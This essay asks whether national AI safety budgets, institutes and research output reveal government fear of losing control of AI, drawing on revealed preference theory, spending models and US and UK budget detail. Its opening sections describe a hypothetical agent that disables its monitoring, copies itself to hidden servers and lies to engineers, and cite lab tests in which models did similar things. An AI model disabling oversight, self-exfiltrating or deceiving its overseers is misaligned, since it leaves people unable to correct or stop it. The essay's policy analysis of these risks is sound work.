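# National spending and research on AI safety as evidence that governments fear losing control of AI

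## What the figures are meant to show

In the debate about artificial intelligence (AI), loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot reliably correct or stop them. China and the United States, the two leading AI powers, have both said publicly that humans must keep control of the technology, and each wants to know how much the other believes this. Nobody can observe a government's beliefs directly, so analysts look at what it funds: its AI safety budgets, the institutes it has set up, the papers its researchers publish, and the share of its AI investment that goes to safety rather than to more powerful systems.

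### Loss of control and AI safety

Suppose a company gives an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, a cloud computing account and a goal to reach by any means. The agent disables the software that monitors it, copies itself to servers the company does not know about, and lies when the engineers ask what it has done. The engineers can shut down the original but not the copies, because they cannot find them.

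Researchers have produced parts of this scenario in the laboratory. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes an experiment in which researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". The models disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and, when confronted, made false statements about it. In at least one study, a model copied code and weights (the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves) to new servers after researchers had presented them as its own. These were staged tests, and the report reserves the term "loss of control" for much worse cases, in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For that to happen, a system would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability,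 and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. A customer-service chatbot with no access to cloud computing, for example, lacks the opportunity, whatever its other properties.

Definitions of loss of control vary in strictness. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) refers to systems that pursue objectives their operators cannot reliably predict, constrain or override, which can include cases where people later regain control. A looser definition covers more research, so it makes a country look more worried in the figures.

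Experts also disagree about the danger. Some consider loss of control implausible, others think it could end in human extinction, and Bengio and colleagues leave the likelihood open. A government that spends nothing on the problem may therefore have considered the arguments and rejected them.

Loss of control is only one part of AI safety, which in its broad sense covers all work on preventing harm from AI, including robustness (whether a system keeps working under unusual conditions), bias, privacy, harmful content and security. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, in 2025, covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact. The second edition kept the title but dropped those topics to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. Sheehan (2024) explains in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means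 both safety and security, so a Chinese document on AI *anquan* may concern runaway systems, hacking or politically sensitive text.

Alignment research is the much narrower work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment that shows the kind of failure it tries to prevent. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to go to a location, and its trainers had mistaken this for learning to fetch the coin.

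Loss-of-control research is a part of AI safety that includes alignment, but also work that assumes alignment may fail, such as methods for overseeing a system that its makers do not trust and tests for deception or the ability to act autonomously. Developing a monitor that catches a model switching off its own oversight is loss-of-control research even if the model's aims remain unchanged. Auditing a hiring program for racial bias is also AI safety in the broad sense, but it has nothing to do with loss of control, so a national total for "AI safety" may include both kinds of work.

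### Why a rival would want to know

If two governments both think that a rush to build advanced AI could leave them with systems they cannot stop, each would rather slow its most advanced projects than race, provided the other slows too. Their problem is how to reassure each other. If one of them thinks the danger is imaginary, it does best by racing while the other waits, and only inspection and the threat of punishment will hold it to an agreement. A government about to negotiate would like to know which kind of rival it faces, because that determines how much verification it has to demand.

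Shared fear would not be enough to produce an agreement. *The Closing Window* (2026), which examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, argues that even if states share this fear, an international regime of restraint probably needs credible deterrence, which requires states to believe that others will detect violations and respond to them. It adds that leaders may be unwilling to commit to a response, and that after a period of active hostility, even leaders who had both come to see AI as an existential threat would find it extraordinarily difficult to rebuild diplomatic channels.

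Deterrence gives a government a second reason to care what its rival believes. A threat works on an adversary that can perceive it, weigh the consequences and change course. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that an uncontrolled AI system may do none of these things. Threats of retaliation may therefore not deter it. The government has to put pressure on its rival before the rival loses control of the system, and less pressure is needed if the rival already fears that outcome.

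Some strategists go further and propose that states deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the projects, an idea called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) finds that such a standoff may buy time to solve the technical problems, but may also push states to build systems that can prevail over a powerful adversary, and so promote power-seeking in those systems. How a rival would use the extra time depends a good deal on whether it fears its own systems.

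Public statements are weak evidence that governments fear losing control of AI, because a government gives up almost nothing by making them. In Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for measures to "forestall loss of control" of AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that campaigns against building superhuman AI, puts this line first in its compilation of Chinese statements, *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). After Xi visited the White House that September, the Chinese government's account of the meeting affirmed that AI must stay under human control, and the American account announced a dialogue on "super intelligence" and a channel for reporting incidents. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, notes that none of this comes with enforcement or verification.

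When the two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Xi repeated his call for human control, while President Donald Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports a later interview in which the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that both sides had agreed on human involvement in any major military operation. He also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead over China.

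"Human control" does not always mean the same thing in these exchanges. Bessent was talking about who launches an attack, but a state could keep a human in charge of every weapon and still lose control of an AI system in a civilian data centre. Sheehan makes a similar point about an older Communist Party formula, that AI should be safe or secure, reliable and controllable. In his reading, the context for years suggested that the formula referred more to national security and sovereign control over the technology than to the technical safety of the systems.

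A government can also have good reasons to talk about AI safety without being afraid. Former US officials told Chow that safety talks give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities (*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). Chinese officials had repeatedly worried about being shut out of international rule-making, which gave China a reason to attend the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain and sign its declaration. The declaration placed no new requirements on anyone. Sheehan could not tell whether China's signature reflected "genuine concern or simply geopolitical maneuvering". He thought a new Chinese institution for testing frontier AI would be a stronger signal.

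### Revealed concern and its four measures

Sheehan's preference for institutions over declarations rests on the old idea that people show what they care about by what they give up for it. Revealed concern is the worry an observer infers from what a government gives up resources for, rather than from what it says. The idea is close to what scholars of international relations call a costly signal, an act that demands too much for an insincere government to bother with. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) treats such signals as one way for a state to convince others that it will hold back with powerful AI. Whether governments spend enough on safety for it to count as a costly signal is a separate question that needs a formal model of spending.

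Each measure of revealed concern is a proxy for something that cannot be measured directly. The money a state budgets for safety bodies and safety research is meant to show how much priority it gives the problem over other uses of that money. Institutes, with their mandates and staff, are meant to show a decision to build a lasting capacity to deal with it. Counts of research papers are a proxy for how much scientific effort a country puts into safety. The share of AI investment that goes to safety is meant to show how a country weighs caution against speed, since a large safety budget is weaker evidence of concern in a country that spends a thousand times as much on making its systems more powerful.

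Most of the evidence comes from or concerns a few organisations. The UK AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, was formerly the US AI Safety Institute. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models. China's counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of existing universities and research centres that represents the country in international discussions. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found few signs that CnAISDA was set up to test models itself.

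The other two organisations are observers. Concordia AI, based in Beijing, follows Chinese AI safety research and policy and publishes on them in English. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, counts papers by country and topic in its *Research Almanac*.

### From a figure to a belief

The inference from any of these figures to a government's fear depends on four conditions, each of which can fail: there is a recorded figure, some part of it concerns loss of control, that part results from a decision by the state, and the decision is based on a belief about loss of control.

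The recorded figure may be incomplete or wrong. ETO's almanac covers research in English, so a country whose scientists publish partly in another language appears to do less research than it does. Legislatures authorise money that agencies never spend, and public accounts leave out secret programmes. Sources disagree even on when CnAISDA was founded. MIRI's memo gives June 2025, whereas Singer and colleagues describe its launch in February of that year, on the sidelines of the Paris AI Action Summit.

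The part that concerns loss of control is usually smaller than the total, and often nobody has separated it out. ETO found no authoritative definition of AI safety research and had to write its own before it could count any. The work of institutes is also hard to separate. The British and American institutes test whether models could help with biological or cyber attacks, in which people would be misusing AI that still obeys them. Several members of CnAISDA run their own evaluations, which according to Singer and colleagues range from catastrophic risks to outputs that China considers harmful to its national image. Counting the whole budget of any such body as spending on loss of control will overstate the fear behind it.

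A published paper may not reflect any decision by the state. A professor who writes about deceptive models has chosen the topic, with or without a public grant. Sheehan observed in 2024 that Chinese safety research came largely from university groups and that the leading Chinese companies published relatively little of it, unlike their American counterparts. A count of American papers therefore includes much research that private firms chose to fund. This is one reason to take seriously ETO's own warning that research is a "single, incomplete indicator" that should not be used alone to draw general conclusions about which country is ahead.

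The belief behind the decision is the hardest link to check, as CnAISDA shows. It was close to the institution that Sheehan had said would be a stronger signal, but it lacked the testing role he had in mind. Singer and colleagues studied it through dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language sources. They judged that its experts appeared genuinely concerned about catastrophic risk, and that the government probably backed it mainly to take part in global discussions. Both judgements can be right, because the scientists a government supports may hold quite different views from its senior decision-makers. It is most useful to define a government's belief as the view those decision-makers act on.

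Leaders can also be badly frightened of losing control of AI and still spend little on safety research. They might think their own researchers have little to add, or that the remedy is a treaty or a legal limit on development, neither of which needs a large research budget.

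## How far spending can reveal a belief

A government with a small AI safety budget may not fear losing control of AI, or it may expect little from research. To tell which, an observer has to know what besides fear influenced the budget decision. Economists and philosophers have studied this problem for decades, mostly as it applies to consumers.

### From choices to preferences and beliefs

The American economist Paul Samuelson introduced revealed preference in a 1938 article. Economists then explained purchases by utility, the satisfaction a good gives its buyer, which nobody could measure. Samuelson complained that these explanations had become circular and that even the most modern theory showed "vestigial traces" of utility. He wanted to base the theory on the purchases themselves.

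*Samuelson’s Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) sets out the principle in its modern form. Suppose a shopper pays $10 for a basket of apples when she could have bought a basket of pears for $8. Her purchase reveals that she prefers the apples. Under Samuelson's "weak axiom", she should not buy the pears on another day when she can afford the apples. An observer who sees her shop at many prices can test whether her choices are consistent and predict some of her later ones.

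Inferring preferences from purchases works for groceries because shoppers know what they are buying. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) notes that models of consumer choice usually leave out beliefs because they assume that buyers have all the relevant information. Beck repeats an example in which that assumption fails. Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, mistaking it for avocado cream. An observer unaware of the mistake will conclude that Sam loves wasabi, while someone who already knows that Sam hates wasabi can infer that Sam took it for something else. To infer either a belief or a preference from a choice, an observer must already know the other.

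People who study safety budgets to learn whether a government fears losing control of AI first need to know what that government values and what it thinks its money will buy.

*Measuring Expectations* (Manski 2004) shows that an observer who doesn't know what people expect can badly misread their choices. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the split, with both getting nothing after a rejection. Proposers often offer half. A purely selfish proposer may do this too, although experimenters had taken it as a sign that people care about fairness. For example, a selfish proposer with $100 who thinks the chance of acceptance equals the percentage offered does best by offering $50. That gives a 50% chance of keeping $50, worth $25 on average, while offering $40 gives a 40% chance of keeping $60, worth $24. Manski combined two kinds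 of preference with three kinds of expectation, and four of the six resulting types offered an even split.

Manski's example from education is closer to the case of governments. Economists who study why young people stay in school have to assume what returns they expect from it. Manski showed that a researcher who wrongly assumes that students take their own ability into account may conclude that they are unconcerned with the returns to schooling. Similarly, an analyst who misjudges how useful a government thinks safety research is can conclude that the government is unconcerned about AI.

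Manski's remedy is to ask people directly for their probabilities. That works in a survey of students, but not with a rival's leaders.

Some philosophers think economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference. Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, calls it unclear and argues that its defenders turned a reasonable demand for testable theories into a mistaken ban on mental states. The difficulty is especially clear in game theory, where outcomes depend on what other players do. A government in an AI race may prefer that both sides slow down rather than both race, but it can't choose between those outcomes on its own, so its decision to race doesn't reveal that preference.

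In the main reply, *In defence of revealed preference theory*, Thoma (2020) accepts a "limited mentalism", in which the economist uses the agent's beliefs only to describe the options. On this view, Sam chose a spoonful of what Sam believed to be avocado cream, and that choice does reveal a preference. Thoma's rule is to include in the description any feature whose perceived presence would change the agent's choice. Beck objects that these are simply the features the agent's preferences respond to, so to apply the rule an economist already needs the information about motives that the theory was meant to avoid.

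Scholars also disagree about what a preference is. If it is only a pattern in someone's choices, it seems unable to explain them. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that explaining means, roughly, bringing many facts under a few patterns, so a preference need not be a cause to explain choices. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, hold that preferences and beliefs are as real as electrons, which also can't be observed directly.

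An analyst of budgets does not need to settle most of this, because even Thoma's defence requires someone to supply the agent's beliefs from outside. *A Critique of Hausman’s Interpretation of Revealed Preference Theory* goes further, arguing that choices would not reveal preferences even if the beliefs were known, since "efficacy" matters too. For a government that funds safety research, the natural counterpart of efficacy is how well the research works.

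It is also unclear whose belief a budget could reveal. Economists used to treat a household as one person. Demuynck and Hjertstrand report that household purchase data frequently contradict this assumption, and that researchers have moved to models in which the members bargain with each other. A state has many more members, and its safety budget may be a compromise between a worried science ministry and an indifferent treasury, matching the views of neither.

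### A model of spending against a catastrophe

Set the bargaining aside and imagine a state that decides as one person. It believes that a catastrophe will happen with probability p if it does nothing, and that the loss would be L dollars. It can spend s on research, which lowers the probability to p·exp(−k·s). Here exp is the exponential function and k measures how well research works. Under this formula every additional billion dollars removes the same fraction of whatever risk remains. The state's total expected cost is

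s + p·L·exp(−k·s)

and it picks the s that makes this sum as small as possible. One more dollar of research costs a dollar and reduces the expected loss by k·p·L·exp(−k·s) dollars. The state keeps spending until the saving has fallen to exactly one dollar, which happens when exp(k·s) = k·p·L. The best amount is therefore

s* = ln(k·p·L)/k

provided that k·p·L is greater than 1. Otherwise even the first dollar saves no more than it costs, and the state should spend nothing.

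Let L be $100 trillion, roughly a year's output of the world economy, and let k be 0.1 per billion dollars, so that $1 billion removes almost a tenth of the remaining risk. A state that puts the probability at 1% should then spend about $46 billion. One that puts it at 0.1% should spend about $23 billion. A tenfold difference in belief only doubles the spending, because both states should stop spending when the remaining risk reaches 0.01%. Each tenfold reduction costs about $23 billion, and the more worried state needs two reductions instead of one.

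Changing the effectiveness of research can matter far more. If k is 0.0005, a billion dollars removes 0.05% of the risk, and the state that believes in a 1% chance of catastrophe spends nothing. The table gives more cases, all with a loss of $100 trillion.

| Believed probability p | Effectiveness k, per $ billion | k·p·L | Best spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 1 | zero |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 10 | $23 billion |
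| 1% | 0.1 | 100 | $46 billion |
| 10% | 0.1 | 1,000 | $69 billion |
| 1% | 0.0005 | 0.5 | zero |
| 1% | 0.01 | 10 | $230 billion |
| 1% | 1 | 1,000 | $6.9 billion |

With the risk fixed at 1%, spending is zero when research is nearly useless, very large when it works moderately well, and small again when it works so well that a few billion dollars are enough. A state that believes the risk is 1% and research is very effective spends $6.9 billion. This is less than a third of what a state that believes the risk is 0.1% spends when research is less effective, so ranking the two by budget would wrongly place the less fearful state first.

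The state's spending depends on k and the product k·p·L, so the probability p enters only as a multiple of the loss L. For a given k, a government that sees a 1% chance of a $100 trillion loss spends the same as one that sees a 10% chance of a $10 trillion loss. The size of the loss also depends partly on values, including whether leaders count foreigners, future generations or only the survival of their own rule.

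Spending does set a minimum on the expected loss, p·L. Rearranging the formula gives p·L = exp(k·s)/k, which is at least about 2.7 times s for any k. A state that spends $100 million purely to reduce this risk must expect to lose at least $270 million. If L is $100 trillion, that requires a probability of only about three in a million. A small budget is compatible with any degree of fear because spending does not set a maximum on the expected loss.

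### Jones's estimate of what to spend

The values of k and L above are only illustrations. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, by the Stanford economist Jones (2025), uses a similar model with values chosen to resemble the United States. In the model, a typical person divides income between consumption and reducing the risk of extinction from AI. The risk arrives once, at the end of a ten-year period. Spending reduces it by the same exponential rule, except that part of the risk remains however much is spent.

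In the baseline case, the risk is 1% without any spending, and money can remove at most half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. Jones values a life at $10 million, a standard figure in American safety regulation and about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. He gives no weight to future generations. Each further cut in consumption hurts more than the last, which keeps optimal spending from growing too fast.

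The optimum under these assumptions is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. It depends heavily on the inputs.

| Change from the baseline | Optimal spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 |
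| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| The risk arrives after 20 years | 10.2 |
| Modest concern for future generations | 29.5 |

Better research and worse research both lower the optimum here, just as in the simpler model.

Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations that drew them at random, with the initial risk anywhere between zero and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in about 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. The zeros came from combinations of low risk and ineffective spending. Either lowering the baseline risk from 1% to 0.1% or making research five times less effective is enough to bring the optimum to zero. When Jones let the initial risk range up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of zeros fell to about 13%.

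I would be cautious about the size of these numbers.

Jones puts the willingness to pay for eliminating all of the removable risk at 60% of one year's GDP. Spread over the ten years before the risk arrives, that is 6% of GDP a year, yet the baseline optimum is 15.8% a year for eliminating only two thirds of it. The March 2025 version of the paper appears to count ten years of the spending's effect but only one year of its cost. Counting all ten years of cost lowers the baseline optimum to zero, and spending is worthwhile only if the initial risk exceeds about 2.4%. With a 5% risk, the optimum would be about 8% of GDP. A 5% risk is not an extreme assumption, since Jones cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

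Jones told Gilson (2026), who wrote about the work for Stanford's business school, that the right amount to spend is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". One percent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, and no government's AI safety budget is close to that. This gap does not by itself show that governments do not believe in the danger.

The conclusion would follow if governments that believed in a risk reliably spent what a cost-benefit model recommends. Jones argues that societies should probably invest more, not that governments follow such a model. A government could also accept that the risk is 1%, do the calculation with the full cost included, and conclude that it should spend nothing. If a government's budget is very small, at least one of these is probably false: it thinks the risk is substantial, it thinks research would reduce the risk at a reasonable price,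 it values its citizens' lives at the usual rate, and it acts on all of this. We can't tell from the budget which one is false.

### Treating a figure as evidence

A spending figure can make it more or less likely that a government holds a belief, even if it cannot prove it. Suppose an analyst starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that a government is seriously worried about losing control of AI. The government then founds an AI safety institute. The analyst thinks a worried government would have an 80% chance of doing this, and an unworried one a 50% chance, because it might want to attract companies or get a seat at summits. Out of 1,000 such governments, 240 of the 300 worried ones would found an institute, and so would 350 of the 700 unworried ones. The chance that a government with an institute is worried is therefore 240 out of 590, or about 41%.

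Now suppose the government instead postpones a prestigious AI project of its own and gives the computing power to safety researchers. Even a worried government might well not do this, so the analyst puts the probability at 0.4 for a worried government and only 0.05 for an unworried one. This time 120 worried governments and 35 unworried ones would act, and the chance that the government is worried rises to about 77%.

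The difference comes from the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is if the government is worried than if it is not. The ratio is 1.6 for the institute and 8 for the postponed project. An act that few worried governments take can still be strong evidence of worry if unworried governments hardly ever take it.

What a government has not done is also evidence. If it has no institute, the chance that it is worried falls from 30% to about 15%. If it has not postponed a project, the chance falls only from 30% to about 21%, because most worried governments would not have postponed one either.

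These probabilities have to be estimated, and the hardest to estimate is how often an unworried government would do the same thing, because few governments can be confidently classed as unworried. The result also depends on the analyst's starting estimate. After learning of the postponed project, an analyst who began at 10% would reach 47%, and one who began at 60% would reach 92%.

Analysts can most easily deceive themselves when they combine several indicators. Suppose a country has a safety budget, an institute and a growing number of safety papers, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.6. Multiplying the three ratios gives about 4.1, which would raise the chance that its government is worried from 30% to 64%. But the budget may pay for the institute, and the institute's staff may write the papers. Once the money is approved, the institute and the papers will probably follow whether or not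 anyone in government is afraid. They then add almost no evidence beyond the budget itself, which alone raises the chance to about 41%.

Each new indicator should be judged by how probable it is given the ones already counted. If a worried government with an institute would produce a good number of papers with probability 0.9, and an unworried government with an institute would do so with probability 0.75, the papers have a likelihood ratio of 1.2 and raise the chance that the government is worried from 41% to 45%. Indicators can also overlap without sharing any money. A government that wants influence over international rules has a reason to fund an institute, send scientists to conferences and sign declarations. The safety share of AI investment overlaps with the safety budget because the share is calculated from the budget.

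### Changes and sacrifices

Comparing a government with its own past removes some of the unknowns. In the spending model, if L and k stay the same while spending rises from s₁ to s₂, the believed probability has grown by a factor of exp(k·(s₂ − s₁)). The loss cancels out, so the analyst doesn't need to know how the government values a catastrophe. With k at 0.1, an extra $7 billion means that the believed probability has roughly doubled. Even without knowing k, the analyst can tell whether the believed probability rose or fell.

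A change in safety spending indicates a change in fear only if research has not become more or less promising in the meantime, so timing matters. If a government raises its safety budget soon after an AI system has evaded its operators, and nobody has discovered a better research method, greater fear is a good explanation. A rise that follows a breakthrough in safety research may only mean that the money now buys more. Total spending is harder to interpret than changes in it because the total includes commitments that earlier governments made. It sometimes also includes old programmes under a new name, as when a ministry relabels its cybersecurity work as AI safety, which raises the total without requiring the ministry to give anything up.

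The belief that can be inferred from spending also depends on what the money would otherwise have bought. The model assumes that each dollar of research costs one dollar, but leaders give up more when that dollar comes from a programme they care about than when it comes from a growing budget with room to spare. Suppose every dollar for safety comes out of a military AI project that leaders value at three dollars for each dollar spent. Explaining $23 billion of safety spending would then require a believed probability of 0.3% instead of 0.1%.

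Safety spending is a costly signal of worry only when it exceeds what an unworried government would pay to look responsible. Suppose looking responsible about AI is worth $1 billion to an unworried government, in diplomatic access and public approval. It would pay $200 million for that appearance, so a $200 million safety budget does little to distinguish it from a worried government. A $5 billion budget would distinguish them, because the appearance is not worth that much. The threshold depends on the benefits of looking worried, which differ between countries and can be large for a government that other states might otherwise shut out of negotiations.

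Jones's comparison with Covid-19 illustrates this kind of sacrifice. The United States lost economic activity worth nearly 4% of GDP during a pandemic with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Very little of that loss would appear in a budget for pandemic research, because it was the value of work, travel and trade that people gave up. Many people chose to stay at home, so part of the loss reflects the public's fear rather than the government's. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be a state holding back a system that its armed forces or companies wanted to use, and that sacrifice might never appear in its safety spending.

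## Government budgets for AI safety

Neither the British nor the American budget has a single line for AI safety, so an analyst who wants a national figure has to calculate one. This requires finding the lines that fund safety work, checking whether each amount was spent or only promised, dividing multi-year sums by year, removing duplicates and money from other funders, and converting currencies. A mistake at any step can easily double the total.

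### From promise to payment

Budget figures change as money moves through government, and American documents show this best. A president or minister may announce a sum, but the announcement is not binding. Congress can pass an authorisation, a law that permits a programme and sets how much it may receive but provides no money. An appropriation provides the money. The agency then takes on obligations, for example by signing a contract or hiring a scientist, and an outlay occurs only when the Treasury pays.

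CAISI, the American institute, belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* covers all of the agency's AI work. For fiscal year 2025, which ended in September 2025, Congress appropriated $51 million for this work and NIST obligated $38.2 million, about three quarters. For 2026, Congress appropriated $56 million and NIST planned to obligate $70 million. The two-year totals nearly match, so most of the 2025 shortfall was a delay in spending.

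Appropriations rose by 10% and obligations by 83%. Comparing the 2025 appropriation with the 2026 obligations gives a rise of 37%, but this mistakenly mixes two measures. The appropriation is usually better evidence of what a government believes, because legislators decided on it. Obligations are a better guide to how much work an agency is doing, because they also depend on how fast it can hire people and sign contracts.

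NIST puts CAISI's own base budget at $11 million, about a fifth of the $56 million. According to Federal Budget IQ, which follows US spending bills, the instructions accompanying the 2026 appropriation required NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI and allowed "up to" $10 million of that for CAISI. NIST could therefore give CAISI much less than $10 million and still follow the instructions.

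The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, counts about $15 million for the same year. Its total includes half of a $10 million loan that CAISI draws on over 2025 and 2026. The loan comes from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government technology. An analyst could defend any of the three amounts, although the highest is 50% higher than the lowest.

For 2027, NIST asked Congress for another $16 million for CAISI, which would bring its funding to $27 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a June presentation by two NIST officials, puts the target at $28 million. The extra million probably comes from a different starting point. NIST's AI line would rise by $17 million from its 2026 level, but by $16 million from a base that NIST had already adjusted for inflation. A reader who missed this could think the administration had raised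 its request by June because new AI models had alarmed Washington.

### Britain in 2026/27

The largest item in the British figure for the financial year that began in April 2026 is funding for the AI Security Institute. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology planned to give the institute £66 million in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the following four years (DSIT, 2025). According to a footnote, this money maintains current operations.

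The UK government publicised the institute's funding as £240 million, which is £60 million a year for four years. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* gives the £240 million as part of £2 billion for an AI action plan in June 2025. The government announced the same money again that October as part of £55 billion for research, so adding the two announcements would count it twice. The four-year total also obscures a cut, since £60 million a year is 9% less than the institute had in 2025/26, even before inflation.

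The £60 million is planned spending. DSIT calls its figures a guide because it may move money between years and programmes, and warns that they will not necessarily match outturn, the British term for actual spending. The outturn for 2026/27 cannot be known before the year ends in March 2027.

The institute leads a £5 million Challenge Fund. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* reports that the fund offers up to £200,000 per project for work on problems such as AI misuse and the protection of critical systems. The money probably comes from the institute's own budget, in which case adding the two together would count it twice.

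The Alignment Project, a fund that the institute runs for alignment research around the world, is harder to count. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* puts the money available in February 2026 at £27 million. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of this, and other companies, charities and foreign bodies also contributed, so British public money makes up less than £21.4 million. Part of that may already be counted in the institute's £60 million. The project therefore adds between almost nothing and £21.4 million to the British figure, and the upper end assumes that it pays out everything within a year.

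That gives a total of £60 million to £81.4 million. *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (Hürriyet Daily News, October 2026) converts £120 million to $161 million, and at that rate the British total is $80 million to $109 million. Simply adding up the announcements, with the £240 million counted twice, would give £512 million, or $687 million.

Converting budgets to dollars at market exchange rates works less well for salaries than for computer chips, which have a world price, because scientists who do the same job can be paid much less in one country than in another. A budget in a country with lower salaries therefore buys more research than its dollar value suggests.

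### Ten governments

Most other governments' figures are older and less detailed. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, collected many of them in 2024 for *The global AI safety institute network, explained*. Its overview lists £100 million for the British institute, with funding secured until 2030, which could be misread as the total for the whole period. CFG explains further down that the £100 million was an initial investment and that the government had also promised to maintain the institute's yearly funding. Spreading the £100 million over six years would therefore understate the budget, giving about £17 million a year, less than a third of what DSIT later planned.

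The table shows each country's main commitment. The yearly values are rough, and the older figures use exchange rates from around the time of the announcement.

| Government | Amount | Status and date | Yearly value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £60 million a year to 2029/30 | Planned in October 2025; the government announced £120 million more in October 2026 | $80 million before the increase | DSIT, Hürriyet Daily News |
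| United States | Up to $10 million, or about $15 million with the loan | Appropriated for fiscal 2026 | $10–15 million | Federal Budget IQ, IFP |
| European Union | €46.5 million | Initial budget of the AI Office, 2024 | $10 million if it lasts five years | CFG |
| Canada | C$50 million | Federal budget for 2024–29 | $7 million | CFG |
| Singapore | S$50 million | Setup grant, 2022 | $7 million if it lasts five years | CFG |
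| India | ₹20.46 crore (204.6 million rupees) | Safety part of the national AI mission, 2024 | $0.5 million if it lasts five years | Secondary reports |
| Japan | Unclear | As of 2024 | – | CFG |
| France | Unclear | As of 2024 | – | CFG |
| South Korea | No detailed plan | As of 2024 | – | CFG |
| Australia | No detailed plan | As of 2024 | – | CFG |

Singapore gave its S$50 million grant to a Digital Trust Centre in 2022, a year before Britain founded the first AI safety institute. Singapore later made the centre its own AI safety institute, but it had not awarded the grant for that purpose. CFG could not tell how much of the grant remained.

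The European money came from existing budgets. The European Commission may have given up something else to fund the AI Office, which would suggest the office was a priority, or it may have relabeled the salaries of staff who already worked on AI. The total doesn't show which. The AI Office also enforces the EU's AI law, so some of its budget pays for regulatory work that the other institutes do not do.

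Japan and France placed their AI safety work inside existing public bodies, where salaries and offices may not be listed separately in the accounts, so a missing figure does not mean that they spend nothing. Australia had no detailed plan in 2024, but it now has an institute that helps fund the British Alignment Project.

India's safety budget is the smallest. Its AI mission has a budget of ₹10,372 crore (about $1.25 billion), of which ₹20.46 crore (about $2.5 million) is for "safe and trusted" AI. Counting the whole mission as safety spending would overstate that spending by a factor of about 500.

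### Money outside the institutes

Much of the public funding for AI research reaches universities through agencies that fund all the sciences. UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years. Its strategy includes explainable AI and systems that keep a human in the loop, and analysts would disagree about whether this work counts as safety research. If 15% of the money counted as safety spending, UKRI would be spending as much on safety as the AI Security Institute does.

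The US National Science Foundation (NSF) presents the same problem on a larger scale, because its budget covers everything from astronomy to computer science and finding the AI safety part means classifying individual grants. *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, an analysis by the advocacy group Stand Up for Science Foundation, compares the NSF's $8.75 billion for fiscal 2026 with the proposals for 2027. The president asked for $3.96 billion, the House committee proposed $7 billion and the Senate bill $8.83 billion. The president's request would cut the budget by $4.79 billion. If a third of 1% of that cut fell on AI safety research, it would cancel out the $16 million that the same administration wanted to add to CAISI.

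Defence research may be larger still. IFP compares the $84 million a year it thinks CAISI needs to a medium-sized project at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. One such project would cost more than five times CAISI's current funding, so the American total depends heavily on which defence projects an analyst counts as AI safety. For example, research that makes a drone's vision system harder to fool improves robustness but has little to do with AI systems that resist correction.

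European research grants are hard to attribute to a single funder. Britain pays to take part in Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, and DSIT budgeted £2.1 billion for EU programmes, including Horizon, in 2026/27. An analyst can credit a Horizon grant for AI safety to the EU or credit part of it to Britain, but a world total that does both counts the British part twice.

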